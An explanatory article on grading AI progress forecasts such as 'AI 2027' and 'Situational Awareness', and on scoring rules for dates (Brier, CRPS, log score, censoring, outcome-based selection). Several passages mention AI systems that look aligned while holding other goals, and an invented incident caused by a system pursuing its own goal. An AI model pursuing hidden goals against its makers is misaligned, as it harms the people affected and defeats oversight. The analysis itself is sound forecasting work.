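| 70% | August, low end | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 90% | August, high end | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The February data alone can put the automation of coding anywhere from April 2027 to April 2028, even when everyone agrees on the facts. The actual forecast was later than the stretched dates because it included an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff. It placed the period from coding automation to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

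Some of the rise between February and August reflects faster progress. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, while the largest AI company in the scenario earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's figure also exceeds the scenario's $55 billion for the end of the year, so on this metric the pace was at least 1.2 and the scenario was too slow.

But the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, also changed the list of predictions. It reports that it removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, skipped a prediction about the leading Chinese company's computing power for lack of data, and split one metric into two. There is good reason to drop old predictions, since someone reading in August wants to know the recent pace. The SWE-bench prediction had been among the slow ones and most of the computing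 predictions had been on pace, so it isn't obvious whether the changes raised or lowered the average. Grading the old list as well would have separated changes in AI progress from the effect of changing the list.

### Problems with single metrics

METR measures an AI's time horizon, the length of coding task it can complete with a given reliability, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported how progress at 80% reliability compared with two forecast lines. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a typical path from their April 2025 model, chosen to match the story's speed, and 0.66 times as fast as the line on the graph they had shared. The second figure is lower because the graph contained an error. A strict grader would use the graph because readers saw it, but the model is better evidence of what the forecasters believed.

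The worst result in February was 17%, for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI companies' own software research. The Second Thoughts post argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, because the feedback loop depends on it. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had grown at about the expected rate, but from a lower starting point than he and his colleagues had assumed. After they published the scenario, METR reported a randomized trial in which experienced open-source programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. Kokotajlo and his colleagues lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the story.

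The pace formula gives zero whenever today's level equals the level on the story's first day, however much the real level has grown, because the story took no time to reach it. The 17% therefore mostly measures a mistake about the state of the world in April 2025. That mistake still counts as an error in the forecast, and it does delay the loop, but it doesn't mean that AI's contribution to research is growing at a sixth of the forecast speed.

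In August the largest error was about public attention to AI, which the authors measured with a particular survey. The survey showed no increase, but AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one author suggested that they might have left the metric out, because public attention doesn't change how fast AI progresses. Leaving it out would have made their forecast dates earlier.

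He is right that public attention is a poor measure of how fast AI capabilities are advancing. But the authors chose the metric before they knew the result, and a forecaster who drops metrics after they fail can make almost any forecast look good. A commenter in the same discussion proposed grading public attention separately and leaving it out of the estimate of pace, which would avoid both problems.

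These judgement calls matter more because the forecasters are grading themselves. In the story, Chinese models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. The August post puts the real gap at about seven months in the version on the AI Futures Project's blog and about four in the forum version, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Both versions call the prediction "basically right". In the comments on the February grading, a reader of the blog asked why the forecasters had marked predictions about Agent-1, OpenBrain's model of late 2025, as mostly correct. The reader thought the forecasters' graph showed that no real model yet had Agent-1's time horizon. If the reader was right, the forecasters graded the descriptions more leniently than the numbers.

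Another reader objected that Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade benchmark scores rigorously but had no comparable way to grade claims about alignment, which is whether AI systems have the goals their makers intend. A model can look aligned until something goes wrong. This gap matters because people read the scenario mainly as a warning. Still, there's little sign that Lifland and Kokotajlo tried to flatter themselves. They chose the lower average, graded uplift harshly, and published the spreadsheet behind their figures so that others could redo the calculations.

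### Slower than the story, or slower than expected?

A pace of 75% means that events are slower than the story, but not necessarily slower than its authors expected, because 2027 was their most likely year and their medians were later. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors started writing in 2024. That median had moved later by publication, but resetting the story in 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

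Lifland's own median forecast for a "superhuman coder", an AI that outdoes the best engineers at programming, was 2030. In the story this happens in March 2027, 1.9 years after publication, while 2030 falls 4.75 to 5.75 years after publication. His median therefore implied that events would move at 33% to 40% of the story's speed. If they keep moving at 75% of that speed until that milestone, the superhuman coder will arrive later than in the story but earlier than Lifland's median.

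He might also have expected early progress to keep up with the story and the delays to come later. In that case the gradings so far provide little evidence about his median. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* makes a similar point about expert surveys. Somebody can expect rapid benchmark gains and still expect human-level AI to take a long time, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters.

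The authors' dates moved later during 2025, towards those in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). FutureSearch's forecasters had contributed to the original timeline forecast and had been the most cautious, with a median of 2032. Marcus announced the scenario's postponement during this period. Then progress in AI coding sped up, and the authors' dates moved earlier. The medians below are for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using. This is a slightly lower bar than a superhuman coder.

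| Forecaster | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons and to the performance of new coding models. FutureSearch also moved its superhuman coder forecast one year earlier, to 2031. In January, the lead author's forecast was nearly three years later than the scenario's timeline, but most of that difference had gone by August. The January and August forecasts are not strictly comparable, because in August the authors made explicit that their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

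Kokotajlo and Lifland agree on the pace multiplier, yet their medians are more than two years apart. Kokotajlo moved his own forecast only one month earlier because of the grading. Although the scorecards are detailed, both forecasts depend mostly on other evidence.

### When events come in a different order

A single multiplier works only if events happen in the order the scenario predicted, just more slowly. An independent tracker of 53 predictions from *AI 2027* suggests that they don't, and that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. The tracker's author reports that most of the predictions about capabilities are running behind, while several about security, safety and government are early.

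The main example is hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, and that this skill had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. The tracker's author matches this result to Agent-2, OpenBrain's model in early 2027, and counts the result as about a year early. FutureSearch matches it to the story's section on late 2025, where the training that teaches Agent-1 to write code also makes it a good hacker. Compared with that passage, Mythos was a few months late.

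In the story, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe Agent-1 as a good hacker and Agent-2 as only a little worse than the best human hackers, so a grader has to decide how good Mythos is. Finding thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser fits the description of Agent-2 better, which favours the tracker's verdict. If that verdict is right, anyone who planned their cyber defences by assuming the whole story would unfold at 0.75 times the forecast pace would have prepared too late.

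The tracker's overall score is less informative. The tracker marks 27 of the 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. Leaving out those that are emerging or not yet testable raises the success rate to 27 out of 31, or 87%. The count of only four behind is also hard to reconcile with the statement that most capability predictions are late.

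FutureSearch found looser parallels in politics. In the story, officials get people who sympathize with AI safety sidelined or fired in May 2027. In February 2026, the US defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to cross certain lines in its military work. The forecaster who wrote the review admitted he couldn't measure how many of a story's details were right or how close they were. A reader who looks for resemblances afterwards will find some among so many details, so these parallels deserve less weight than a metric chosen in advance.

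The forecast about China is the clearest miss. In the story, the Chinese leadership commits to an all-out AI effort in mid-2026 and starts to nationalize research, and a single group ends up using almost half of the country's AI computing power. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project concluded that this had not happened, and that outsiders would probably have heard if it had.

By the authors' own method, though, August was too soon to call it a miss. The event was forecast for mid-2026, 1.25 years after publication. At a pace of 0.75, it would take 1.67 years and happen at the end of November 2026. At 0.65, it would happen in March 2027. The data available in August showed only that the pace for this event was at most about 0.9. An event that hasn't happened has no measured pace, so it drops out of the average, as the surviving products did in the simulation by Taggart and colleagues. Leaving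 out such events makes reality look closer to the story than it is.

If the Chinese effort never comes, giving the story later dates won't correct it. In the story, China steals OpenBrain's model because it has fallen behind and its leaders care about that. The theft intensifies the race, which is why the Americans decide not to slow down. Without the Chinese effort, something else would have to create the same pressure. Competition between American companies might, since in February Lifland and Kokotajlo found the leading ones zero to two months apart, compared with three to nine in the story. But that would be a different mechanism, and the story should get less credit for describing the original one.

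The feedback loop has hardly been tested. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their forecast up to the end of 2026 relied heavily on extending existing trends, and that AI's effects on AI research would become major only after that. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is two stories, one in which things carry on fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which AI makes an enormous leap, and that getting the first right doesn't imply getting the second right. The blog's author wrote that people who expect an explosion and people who expect a slow, complicated transition make much the same predictions until AI is very capable. Lifland disagreed, saying he expects plenty of evidence before then, although it will take care to interpret.

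Lifland is probably right in principle, because whether uplift grows or stalls would be evidence for or against the loop. But the authors find uplift the hardest metric to measure. In February they doubted that anyone could be highly confident, even by the end of 2026, about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. The grades so far therefore support the authors' reading of trends much more than their account of what happens when AI starts to improve itself.

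### Two earlier forecasts

Kokotajlo had published a similar forecast, a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that it got many things wrong but was surprisingly successful overall. They credit it with predicting that models would reason step by step in writing, that companies would spend more computing power on each answer, that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips, and that training runs would cost $100 million. Kokotajlo has also acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. The successes are impressive because few people were predicting such things in 2021, but he and his colleagues chose which ones to list, so the list doesn't give a success rate.

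*Situational Awareness*, a long essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, has had several outside graders. Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models would do the work of an AI researcher. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight of his predictions:

| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| On track | AI outperforms college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026; computing power and algorithms keep improving at the forecast rate; investment accelerates towards trillions of dollars |
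| Wrong | Freely available models fade, and secret algorithms give the US a lasting lead |
| Open | AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027; the US government starts its own project by 2027 or 2028 |
| Too early to grade | An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029; superintelligence and a decisive advantage in the 2030s |

The grader adopted two useful rules. When a claim was ambiguous, he used the meaning a careful reader would have taken from it in 2024, not the one easiest to defend now. He also stated in advance that he would change his "wrong" verdict back to "open" if freely available models fell more than about 18 months behind the best ones for two generations in a row. In mid-2026, he estimated that they were three to six months behind.

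That verdict concerns a mechanism more than a date. Aschenbrenner argued that whoever guarded the best algorithms and models could turn computing power into a lasting national advantage. If others can download nearly equivalent models a few months later, guarding the best ones only delays rivals. A commenter objected that the free models were still far behind and that investors evidently believed in the leaders' advantage. The grader conceded that the margin was not huge. Even so, this is the opposite of a timing miss, because Aschenbrenner's dates for capabilities and investment have held up reasonably well, but part of his explanation of what would follow from them has not.

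A forecast's grade can change within months, as with Aschenbrenner's prediction that annual revenue would reach roughly $100 billion around the middle of 2026. The scorecard counts this as a shortfall because the highest estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July. If their combined revenue is the right measure, the prediction came true almost on time, even though it looked like a clear miss in March.

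### What company leaders mean by six months

Leaders of AI companies rarely publish scenarios or scorecards, but they make many dated claims. Todd found that when they said "six months", the predicted development tended to take six to 18, which is a pace multiplier of between a third and one. This is a rule of thumb, which he doesn't present as a formal score, but it implies that listeners who dismissed the claims as hype did worse than those who allowed up to three times as long.

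In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. According to the review *2025 in AI predictions*, he was probably wrong, though the true figure could be quite high. Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it, which matters a lot because some companies use AI for nearly everything and others barely use it. But not every bold forecast was late. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's recent progress in mathematics, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

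Anthropic has also made an official forecast, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines sceptically. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its definition included matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, which is clearer than most such claims but leaves room to argue about "most". The deadline hasn't passed. Todd's range would put powerful AI anywhere from late 2026 to early 2031, but he derived the range from claims about the next few months, and it may not hold for claims about the next two years.

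## How do scoring rules treat a forecast of when something will happen?

Anthropic forecast powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, but gave no probability for that window or for any other period. In a time-to-event forecast, the forecaster divides 100% among all the dates on which the event might happen and the possibility that it never does. A grader then doesn't have to decide what counts as a near miss, because the forecaster has already said how likely she thought each date was.

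The forecaster from early 2024 who gave a 70% chance of a mostly AI-run intrusion by the end of 2025 never had to say where the other 30% went. Suppose she had, and that two colleagues made forecasts at the same time:

| Forecaster | By the end of 2025 | 2026 to 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Middle | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Sceptic | 5% | 5% | 90% |

In this example the intrusion comes in 2028.

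At the end of 2025 a grader can score only the first column. The event has not happened, so the Brier scores are 0.7² = 0.49 for Early, 0.01 for Middle and 0.0025 for Sceptic. Sceptic is narrowly ahead of Middle, and Early is far behind both.

Once the intrusion has happened, the grader can score the rest. The ranked probability score turns the columns into running totals and adds up the Brier scores at the two cut-offs. Early gave 70% to an intrusion by the end of 2025, which hadn't happened, and 90% to one by the end of 2030, which had, so her score is 0.7² + 0.1² = 0.50. The log score uses only the probability given to the period when the event happened. Early gave that period 20%, so her log score is −ln(0.2) = 1.61.

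| Forecaster | Brier score, end of 2025 | Ranked score, after the event | Log score, after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.61 |
| Middle | 0.01 | 0.37 | 1.20 |
| Sceptic | 0.0025 | 0.81 | 3.00 |

Early loses to Sceptic at the first grading and beats Sceptic at the second, whichever score the grader uses. Both gradings are correct. Early is still penalised for the missed deadline at the second grading, and that penalty makes up 0.49 of her ranked score of 0.50. She overtakes Sceptic only because Sceptic receives a larger penalty for giving just 10% to an intrusion by 2030. Had 2030 ended without an intrusion, the ranked scores would have been 1.30 for Early and 0.01 for Sceptic.

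### Which score gives credit for being close?

*A Market for Trading Forecasts* has an example about wind power that also works with years. Suppose two forecasters both give 60% to 2028, and the event happens that year. One splits the remaining 40% evenly between 2027 and 2029, the other between 2026 and 2030. The first forecast was closer, but they tie at 0.51 under the log score because each gave 60% to the right year. The ranked score, with a cut-off at the end of every year, is 0.08 for the first and 0.16 for the second, where lower is better.

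If Early had assigned no probability to the years 2026 to 2030 and 30% to "later or never", her log score would have been infinite, but her ranked score only 0.58, still better than Sceptic's. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns that ranked scores can be quite lenient towards extreme errors.

However, a ranked score with only two cut-offs gives very crude credit for closeness. Early gets 0.50 whether the intrusion comes in January 2026 or December 2030, although the first would have been a near miss and the second would have been five years late. The remedy is to treat every date as a cut-off, which gives the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Write F(s) for the probability that the event happens by date s, and t for the date on which it does happen. Then

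CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − H(s))² ds

where H(s) is 0 before t and 1 from t onwards. The squared term is the Brier score for the question "will it have happened by date s?", so the CRPS is, as Waghmare and Ziegel put it, the Brier score integrated over all cut-offs. The result is a length of time. If somebody names a single date with complete certainty, F and H disagree only between that date and the real one, and the CRPS is simply the number of days or years by which the forecast was off.

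For the log score, a continuous range of dates raises a different difficulty, since the probability of any exact moment is zero. The grader uses the probability density instead, meaning the probability per day or per year around the date on which the event happened:

Log score = −ln f(t)

According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site adds a small uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast on a date question, so that nobody can receive an extreme score for ruling out the right date.

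To find the CRPS for the three forecasters, suppose that each spreads the probability evenly within each period, starting in January 2024, and that the grader adds up the scores to the end of 2030. The results, in years, depend on when the intrusion comes:

| Date of the intrusion | Early | Middle | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 0.54 | 2.86 | 4.28 |
| Middle of 2028 | 1.79 | 1.23 | 2.09 |
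| End of 2030 | 3.54 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

Early now beats Sceptic only if the intrusion comes before about mid-September 2028. With two cut-offs, she won whenever it came between 2026 and 2030. Each further month of delay worsens a forecaster's score if she gave the event more than a 50% chance of happening by then, and improves it if she gave it less.

Scoring forecasts at a single cut-off can reverse a ranking. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked language models to forecast quantities such as treasuries and populations in a simulated strategy game. On yes-or-no questions, more capable models tended to do better (a rank correlation of +0.45 between capability and accuracy). When the researchers scored whole distributions with the CRPS, more capable models tended to do worse on the longest-range forecasts (−0.42). These models had extrapolated a growth trend,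 so the top of their range was much too high when the growth broke off. A yes-or-no score doesn't depend on how far past the cut-off a forecast goes. The same issue arises with dates, because a forecaster who gives 5% to "by the end of 2025" may expect the event in 2026 or in 2100.

The CRPS is better than the log score for judging whether a forecast's timing was roughly right, because the log score gives no credit for being close. The log score is still useful for identifying false certainty.

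### Scoring before the event has happened

The CRPS doesn't work for a forecast that gives any probability to "never". Suppose all of Sceptic's 90% is for "never". Once the intrusion has happened, Sceptic's F stays at 10% while H stays at 1, so each further year adds 0.9² = 0.81 to the penalty, and the total grows without limit. If Early's remaining 10% were for "never", Early's penalty would also grow without limit, by 0.01 a year. Waghmare and Ziegel define the score only for forecasts with a finite mean, and a forecast with some chance of "never" doesn't have one.

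Taggart and colleagues avoid this by stopping the sum at a fixed date, τ:

CRPS up to τ = ∫₀^τ (F(s) − H(s))² ds

The table of years above already does this, with τ at the end of 2030. This score uses only the part of the forecast that covers dates before τ, so dividing the rest differently between "later" and "never" doesn't change it.

The same change lets a grader score forecasts while the event is still pending, instead of waiting for it and discarding the evidence available so far. If the event hasn't happened by τ, H is zero throughout and the penalty is the sum of F(s)² up to τ. At the end of 2025 this is 0.33 years for Early, 0.007 for Middle and 0.002 for Sceptic. The matching version of the log score is −ln f(t) if the event happens before τ and −ln(1 − F(τ)) if it doesn't. The second formula gives 1.20, 0.11 and 0.05 for the same three forecasts.

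In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) state the general principle of cutting the forecast off in the same way as the observation, then applying an ordinary proper score. Their method also covers studies in which follow-up ends at a different time for each case, provided that, given the known facts about each case, the end of follow-up is unrelated to when the event would have happened. A forecasting site that closed questions early whenever the event began to look unlikely would break that condition.

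Scoring with a fixed cut-off can distinguish between forecasters even when the event is rare. Taggart and colleagues compared two systems that forecast when rivers in an Australian catchment would first reach flood level, with a limit of seven days. More than 81% of the time, the rivers didn't reach even the minor flood level within a week of the forecast. The systems still had significantly different scores, at 3.29 and 3.74 hours. That comparison covered 665 forecast issue times at eight places. AI forecasters have far fewer cases, because some events, such as the arrival of the first superhuman coder, may happen only once.

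### Grading only the events that happened

The set-up of Taggart and colleagues' simulation explains why leaving out the products that were still working favoured early dates. Each product's life has three stages of random length, averaging three months, two months and one month. The best-informed forecaster knows how long each product's first two stages will last and the correct probabilities for the length of the third. A second forecaster also knows the lengths of the first two stages but assumes that the third will average half its true length, so her dates are systematically early.

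| Grading method | Best-informed | Biased towards early dates |
|---|---|---|
| All products, after every one has failed | 0.495 | 0.576 |
| Only products that failed within four months | 0.315 | 0.237 |
| All products, sum stopped at six months | 0.232 | 0.275 |
| All products, sum stopped at twelve months | 0.479 | 0.558 |

These are average CRPS values in months, and lower is better. Only the second method puts the biased forecaster ahead. If the first two stages of a product take three and a half months, it can fail within four months only if its third stage lasts less than half a month. The products that have failed by then therefore mostly have short third stages, and a forecaster who always expects a short third stage looks accurate on them. Stopping the sum at a fixed date ranks the forecasters correctly because products that are still working count against her.

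Statisticians have also used a score that treats the two outcomes differently. If the event has happened by the cut-off, the score counts the full CRPS, including later dates. If it hasn't, the score counts only dates up to the cut-off. Probability placed after the cut-off therefore worsens a forecaster's score if the event comes early, but brings no corresponding benefit if it comes late. In the simulation, the biased forecaster still scored better under this method after two months, by 0.005 to 0.007. Kopper, Rügamer and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Training Survival Models with Scoring Rules* that a version of the integrated Brier score is ubiquitous in survival analysis, even though recent work suggests it isn't proper either.

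Even with the correction, the choice of grading date can change which forecaster scores better. Of two other simulated forecasters, one knew only the length of the first stage but used it well, and the other knew the lengths of the first two stages but expected the third to last three times too long. The second scores better if grading stops at six months (0.380 against 0.440), and the first does if it stops at twelve (0.920 against 0.943). Both results are legitimate, because people who must make decisions at different times need different parts of a forecast. But a grader who chooses the date after seeing the results can choose the winner, so the resolution criteria should specify the date.

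Selecting by outcome causes the same bias when forecasts aren't about dates. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) note in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that the public usually asks about forecasts only after a disaster. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, economists who had predicted it received much attention and credit for superior ability. If people judge forecasts only after catastrophes, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy", and careful forecasters have to choose between being accurate and looking good.

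One simulation used a quantity that mostly falls between −2 and 2. One forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all 10,000 cases, the extremist has a far worse CRPS, where lower is better, at 2.05 against 0.46. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist scores better, at 0.79 against 0.96.

Suppose a grader multiplies each score by a weight that depends on what happened. The forecaster then expects the best result if she multiplies her honest probability of each outcome by its weight, scales the products to add up to 100%, and reports those numbers. A grader who ignores every forecast whose event hasn't happened is using a weight of 1 for "by the grading date" and 0 for "later or never".

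Sceptic, for example, believes 5%, 5% and 90%. If the grader checks in 2030 and scores only events that have happened by then, Sceptic's best report is 50%, 50% and 0%. Sceptic thinks the intrusion will probably never happen, but does best by reporting that it is certain within seven years, because the forecast won't be scored if it doesn't happen.

A list of AI predictions whose deadlines passed without the event has the opposite fault to a list of warnings that came true. It gives a weight of 1 to the outcome "later or never" and 0 to every other outcome, so a forecaster scores best by reporting that the event will not happen by the deadline. Critics of AI forecasting are as likely as its defenders to make the mistake of selecting forecasts by their outcomes.

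Even honest forecasters suffer from this kind of selection. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) uses the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, which leads somebody to ask whether the demand forecast was any good. If people ask this only on days when the strawberries sell out early, even a well-calibrated forecast will seem too low.

A grader can safely select forecasts by what they said or when they were made, for example by taking every forecast from 2024 that gave an event at least 50% by the end of 2026. Lerch and colleagues find no theoretical objection to grouping by the forecast, only to grouping by the outcome. A grader who cares most about certain values can also safely put the weight inside the CRPS integral, where it applies to cut-offs and not to results. That restored the right order in their simulation, by 0.018 to 0.575. The sum that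 stops at τ is a special case of this weighting, with a weight of 1 on every date before τ and 0 afterwards.

Lerch and colleagues add that the dilemma is serious only where events are hard to predict. When forecasters have very good information, the best of them get the best scores even on extreme cases. The timing of AI progress is hard to predict, so this exception is little help to people forecasting it.

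### Rewards that come early

Forecasters may have a reason to favour early dates even if the grader scores every case correctly. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider a forecaster who is rewarded as soon as the result is known and prefers earlier rewards. She can be rewarded early for correctly predicting that an event will happen, but must wait until the deadline if she correctly predicts that it won't.

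If a forecaster values later rewards less, her honest probabilities are again multiplied by weights. Suppose Middle values a given reward at 1 if it comes by the end of 2025, 0.8 if it comes between 2026 and 2030, and 0.6 if she has to wait until the end of 2030 to learn that nothing happened. Her honest 10%, 30% and 60% become 10, 24 and 36, and after scaling she reports about 14%, 34% and 51%. The CRPS is still proper, but she now cares about when she is rewarded as well as about minimising her CRPS.

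Hoga and Lehmann looked for this pattern in predictions by 202 forecasters on Metaculus, which awards reputation points soon after a question resolves. Some questions were about events with a fixed date, such as elections. Others were about events that could happen on any day before a deadline. Forecasters were well calibrated on the first kind, but their probabilities were too high on the second. For events of the second kind that happened 70% of the time, they estimate with a model that the average prediction was 79%, compared with about 70% for equally likely events on a fixed date. The gap remained when they compared each forecaster's own predictions on the two kinds of question and adjusted for topic.

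The overprediction looks real, but impatience is a doubtful explanation. By Hoga and Lehmann's formula, impatience would raise a forecast from 70% to 79% only if the forecaster valued an early reward at least 60% more than the same reward at the deadline. Half of the forecasts were for less than four months ahead, and the reward was mostly points on a website. People may instead expect too much to change. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that they can't fully separate preferences from a bias in judgement. They argue for preferences because predictions were too low on questions about whether something would *not* happen, but people who expect too much change would also make that error.

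Only about 3% of the open-ended predictions concerned AI, and recent forecasts of AI progress have more often been too late than too early, so the result is a poor guide to the direction of error in AI forecasts. Hoga and Lehmann prefer to ask whether the event will have happened by a stated date, and to reward no one until that date, even if the event comes sooner. This remedy is sensible whatever the cause, but it won't help with informal reputations, because people praise a pundit as soon as a prediction comes true.

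### Medians can be scored and means cannot

Many forecasters publish a single date instead of a distribution. Taggart and colleagues prove that a grader who stops observing at a fixed date can fairly score that forecast if it is a median, but not if it is a mean (the average of all possible dates, weighted by their probabilities).

Early gives 90% to an intrusion by the end of 2030 and 10% to a later one or none at all. If that 10% all falls in the middle of 2031, her mean date is May 2026. If it all falls in the middle of 2060, her mean date is April 2029, and if any of it is for "never", the mean is infinite. All these versions give the same probabilities up to the end of 2030, so nothing a grader sees by then can favour one mean over another. Her median is early June 2025 in every version, because her cumulative probability reaches 50% then.

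To score a median, the grader moves any date after τ back to τ, for both the forecast and the event, and counts the time between them. The method extends to other quantiles. The 90% quantile, for example, is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event 90% likely to have happened. For a quantile at level q, forecast date x and event date t, the penalty is

q(t − x) if the event comes after x

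(1 − q)(x − t) if it comes before x

At q = 0.5, the penalty is half the distance between the forecast date and the actual date, so it ranks forecasters the same way the full distance does. A high quantile is meant to be a late date, so the penalty is heavier if the event comes after that date than if it comes equally far before it.

Scoring only the medians discards a lot of information. If the intrusion happens in mid-2028 and the grader scores the forecasts at the end of 2030, Early's median is off by just over three years. Middle and Sceptic both have medians after 2030, so the grader moves both to the end of 2030, which makes each off by two and a half years. They tie, although Middle thought an intrusion by then was four times as likely as Sceptic did. Early comes last, although the ranked score put her ahead of Sceptic.

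High quantiles produce even more ties. In the simulation of products that wear out, two forecasters with different information had 90% quantiles beyond the six-month cut-off in about 97% of cases. Their scores didn't differ significantly with 10,000 products, and it took 500,000 to show that the better-informed forecaster scored better.

This limits what anyone can learn from the medians that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* publish. If no automated coder exists at the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's latest median, November 2027, will already be off by more than a year, while Lifland's, January 2030, will have no measured error because its date hasn't come. If both also published their probabilities for each year, graders could start comparing them well before either median passes.

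## How can the mechanism and the date be scored separately?

Scores for dates ignore the mechanism, so a forecaster who wants credit for it has to give it a probability of its own. One way is to break the forecast into three questions. Does the event happen by a fixed horizon? If so, what causes it? And given that cause, when does it happen? Multiplying the answers gives the probability of any particular outcome:

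P(event by horizon, from cause j, on date t) = P(event by horizon) × P(cause j, given the event) × P(date t, given the event and cause j)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the log score of the whole forecast is the sum of the log scores of the three answers.

In an invented example, two forecasters, D and E, estimate at the start of 2026 the chance of a serious AI incident by the end of 2030. D says 80%. If one happens, D gives a 90% chance that the cause will be a system pursuing its own goal, rather than, say, a criminal misusing AI, and a 25% chance that it will happen after 2026. E's corresponding estimates are 40%, 30% and 80%. Both think the cause makes no difference to the date. The first serious incident happens in 2028, and the judges agree that the cause was a system pursuing its own goal.

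| Question | D's answer | E's answer | D's log score | E's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident by the end of 2030? | 80% | 40% | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| A system pursuing its own goal? | 90% | 30% | 0.11 | 1.20 |
| After 2026? | 25% | 80% | 1.39 | 0.22 |
| All three | 18% | 9.6% | 1.71 | 2.34 |

D expected the incident in 2026, and E gave the actual date 3.2 times the probability that D did. D still has the better total score because it gave twice E's probability to the event and three times E's to the cause, which together outweigh E's advantage on the date.

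The total weights the three questions equally, but a reader may care about some more than others. A hospital deciding when to replace its computers, for example, might care mostly about the date. Each part is a proper score for its own question, so a grader can double the weight of the date without giving forecasters a reason to misreport. D's total is then 3.10 and E's is 2.57, so E wins. Because the weights can change who wins, the grader has to fix them before the outcome is known.

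The date part can also use the CRPS, which gives credit for being close to the actual date. This works even for someone who thinks the event may never happen, because the third question assumes it happens by 2030. But the CRPS result is in years, so adding it to the other two parts requires an agreed conversion rate.

The forecast of whether the event happens is always scored, while the forecasts of its cause and date are scored only if it does. This doesn't reward predictions of calamity the way selection by outcome does, because the grader explicitly asks for answers that assume the event. The first score must still be reported with the other two, because otherwise a forecaster who gave the event a 1% chance could win praise for excellent views on its cause and date.

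One question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* covers only the middle step, which is whether an AI failure will be the cause if a global catastrophe occurs. 468 forecasters put the chance at 25%. The probability of an AI catastrophe is that figure multiplied by the chance of a global catastrophe.

### When the date depends on the cause

*On Testing Dependence between Time to Failure and Cause of Failure* points out that analysts can study the date and cause of a failure separately if the two are independent. With AI, they may well be dependent, because criminals can misuse today's systems, while a system that does serious harm in pursuit of its own goal might need abilities that take years to develop.

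Suppose a third forecaster, F, is certain of an incident by 2030 and thinks the two causes equally likely. She expects 80% of own-goal incidents to come after 2026, but only 20% of the others, so overall she gives a 50% chance to a date after 2026. When an own-goal incident happens in 2028, a grader who asks about the cause first gives her 0.69 for the cause and 0.22 for the date. A grader who asks about the date first gives her 0.69 for the date and 0.22 for the cause, because own-goal incidents make up 80% of the incidents she expects after 2026. The total is 0.92 either way, but which of her answers looks weak depends on the order. Asking about the cause first seems more natural for judging a mechanism, since forecasters usually reason from a cause to how long it will take.

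### Why squared errors don't separate

The Brier score doesn't split like this. Take just the first two questions, with p for the probability of the event and q for the probability of the cause that in fact operated. The possible outcomes are no incident, an incident from that cause and an incident from another cause. Adding the squared errors for all of them gives

(1 − p)² + (1 − pq)² + p²(1 − q)²

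= 2(1 − p)² + 2p²(1 − q)² + 2p(1 − p)(1 − q)

In the second line, the first term is the error about the event. The second is the error about the cause multiplied by p², so it shrinks when the forecaster gives the event a lower probability. The third term combines the two errors and can't be assigned to either. E's error about the cause would be 0.98 on this scale if scored on its own. Because E gave the incident only a 40% chance, the second term is 0.16, and another 0.34 is in the combined term.

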